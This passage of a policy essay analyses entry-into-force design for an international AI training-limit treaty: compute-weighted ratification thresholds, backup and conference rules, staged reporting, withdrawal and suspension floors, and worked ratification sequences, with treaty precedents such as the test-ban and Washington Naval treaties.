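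The most useful feature of the cocoa clause for an AI treaty is that it requires states to consent again to a smaller agreement, so a state that ratified because it expected 80 percent coverage could stay out. But the clause set no minimum for the smaller group. An AI treaty that started among states with 5 percent of world compute would restrain almost nothing, so the backup rule should have its own threshold, lower than the main one.

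As the laboratory experiments suggested, a backup also weakens the main rule, because a reluctant state may refuse to ratify in the hope that the others will go ahead without it. This matters less if the backup threshold still cannot be met without the state most likely to hold out.

### A conference to lower the threshold

Drafters could instead let a conference of ratifying states reduce the required share. The test-ban negotiators considered this in June 1996, when their chair, Ambassador Ramaker, proposed a procedure in case some listed states had still not joined after five years. The treaty would then have taken effect with 75 ratifications, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference, which could have brought the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority. A ratifying state that disagreed could have deferred its own membership until every listed state joined.

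Russia and Britain rejected the proposal, though ACRONYM thought it might have succeeded if it had come earlier and used a better list. Now that 179 states have joined, the treaty would almost certainly be in force under the proposed rule, but without most of the states that could test.

Article XIV of the final text provides only for conferences that decide by consensus how to speed up ratification. Delegates called this a "handwringing conference", which was a fair prediction. In a recent declaration, available from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the conference regretted the required states' lack of progress over many years and urged the remaining nine to ratify.

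If a conference could change an AI treaty's threshold and each ratifying state had one vote, forty countries without large data centres could lower the required share of compute from 93 to 75 percent and bind the United States without China. Either the deferral option in Ramaker's proposal or the cocoa rule would prevent this. Without one of them, a large state could not safely ratify early.

### Starting the reporting first

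Some obligations need not wait for the threshold. States that had signed the test-ban treaty set up an organisation in Vienna within six months and gave it $28 million for its first nine months. It has since built what CTBTO (2026) calls a "globe-spanning verification system", even though the ban binds nobody. ACRONYM doubted that inspectors would have the authority to visit suspicious sites before the treaty entered into force, so this arrangement works better for collecting data than for settling a dispute.

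An AI treaty could have three stages:

| Stage | Starts when | What begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | each state ratifies | declarations of installed chips, incident reports |
| Inspection | members hold 75% of world compute | visits to large data centres |
| Training limits | members hold 93% | a cap on the size of training runs |

The early reports would help a panel calculate the shares for the later stages. Inspectors would also have time to learn how to check a data centre before much depended on their findings.

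The disadvantage is that early members would reveal their chip holdings to rivals that revealed nothing. A government might also ratify to take part in the reporting, get credit at home for supporting AI safety, and then lobby quietly against the ratifications needed for the limit to take effect.

The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer started with research and left binding cuts for later, which Finke considers tolerable because ozone depletion was slow. AI develops much faster, so he suggests putting the restrictions in the first stage and postponing only the decision about when to relax them. His argument is persuasive if states are ready to accept a limit at once. If they aren't, the choice is between early reporting and nothing, and early reporting seems clearly better.

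### When a large holder leaves

A weighted threshold determines only when a treaty takes effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its parties fall below the number it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

Under Article 54, a treaty ends in conformity with its own provisions or by the consent of all its parties, so it continues if it has no provision for the parties' share of compute falling below the threshold. A government that wanted to escape a training limit could argue that Article 55 doesn't cover weighted thresholds because it refers to the *number* of parties, but that argument would probably fail because Article 54 would still apply.

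The exception for a fundamental change of circumstances may not help either, because it applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee. If the treaty has a withdrawal clause, its drafters must have foreseen that a party might withdraw.

This has mattered little for climate treaties. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, nearly every other country stayed, and the members still had far more than 55 percent of the emissions in the official table. An American exit from an AI treaty would matter much more. The next table uses the earlier illustrative shares, and its last column assumes that the members are the five holders shown and one state with 1 percent.

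| Holder that leaves | Share left if every state was a member (%) | Share left if members held 93% (%) |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| United States | 28 | 21 |
| China | 90 | 83 |
| European Union | 95 | 88 |
| Malaysia | 97 | 90 |
| Japan | 98 | 91 |

If the United States withdrew and the treaty had no rule for this, China would remain bound by a training limit until it had also given notice and waited out the notice period. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. Even then, if the United States gave notice on 1 January and China took two months to decide to follow, the limit would stop applying to American developers on 1 May and to Chinese developers on 1 July.

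The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, avoided this gap. After about 14 years, any party could end the treaty for everyone with two years' notice, and Japan did. A similar rule for AI would discourage free-riding, since no state could leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. But it would also let a state with 1 percent of world compute end a limit that the United States and China both wanted to keep.

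A suspension rule could be less drastic. If withdrawals brought the members' share of compute below a certain floor, each remaining state could suspend the training limit for itself from the day the departing state was no longer bound by the agreement, while reporting and inspections continued. A floor of 75 percent would allow suspension after an American exit but not a Chinese one, while a floor of 91 percent would allow it after either. The higher floor could also allow suspension if Malaysia left, but the United States and China could choose to keep observing the limit, and probably would.

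Drafters should add a floor that lets the remaining members suspend their obligations if withdrawals bring the members' share of compute below it. Otherwise, the assurance that brought the large powers in would end when one of them left. The floor should be a little below the entry threshold, so that the loss of one very small member doesn't give everyone a way out. It should apply only to withdrawals, because an automatic right to suspend when outsiders build faster than members would reward outsiders for building. In that case, the parties could call a review.

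Finke also recommends that the agreement last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. A high ratification threshold makes that situation more likely, so negotiators who accept a slow start may be able to make the treaty harder to leave.

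### A specimen clause

This clause combines the main choices for a treaty that limits training:

> (1) Reporting duties bind each State 30 days after it ratifies. (2) Training limits bind ratifying States 60 days after ten States holding 93 percent of world installed AI compute have ratified. Later changes in shares do not affect this. (3) The Panel certifies each State's share every 31 March, in 16-bit H100-equivalents, counting each chip for the State where it was located on the previous 31 December. (4) If the limits have not taken effect two years after adoption, the Depositary shall convene the ratifying States. Those that agree may apply the limits among themselves if they hold 75 percent of world installed AI compute.

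The 93 percent threshold preserves China's veto even on a low estimate of smuggling. In the first case, we assume that both large powers want the treaty and that compute shares stay constant.

| Month | Who ratifies | States | Share (%) | Result |
| ---: | --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| 4 | Six states without AI data centres | 6 | 0 | Their reporting begins |
| 9 | United States and China, on the same day | 8 | 82 | Both conditions unmet |
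| 13 | Japan and Malaysia | 10 | 87 | Enough states, too little compute |
| 17 | All 27 EU members | 37 | 92 | One point short |
| 19 | United Arab Emirates | 38 | 94 | Limits start 60 days later |

The treaty stalls for two months at 92 percent, but the United Arab Emirates can't demand much in return for ratifying, because any of six other states with 1 percent each could also have brought the total to the threshold.

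In the second sequence, China stays out.

| Month | Who ratifies | States | Share (%) | Result |
| ---: | --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| 5 | All 27 EU members | 27 | 5 | Their reporting begins |
| 8 | Japan and Malaysia | 29 | 10 | Too little compute |
| 14 | United States | 30 | 82 | Too little compute |
| 20 | United Arab Emirates and the six smaller holders | 37 | 90 | Nobody left but China |
| 24 | Nobody | 37 | 90 | Depositary calls a meeting |

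The main rule has now failed, and the outcome of the meeting depends on the United States. If it agrees to go ahead without China, the limits can cover up to 90 percent of world compute. If it refuses, the other states have only 18 percent, far below the backup threshold, and only the reporting continues. China might hold out in the hope that the United States will restrain itself anyway, but that would be risky.

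A clause requiring ratification by the United States, China and eight other countries would have met its conditions in month 13 of the first sequence, six months sooner, with 87 percent of world compute covered. In the second sequence, it would have stalled in the same way.
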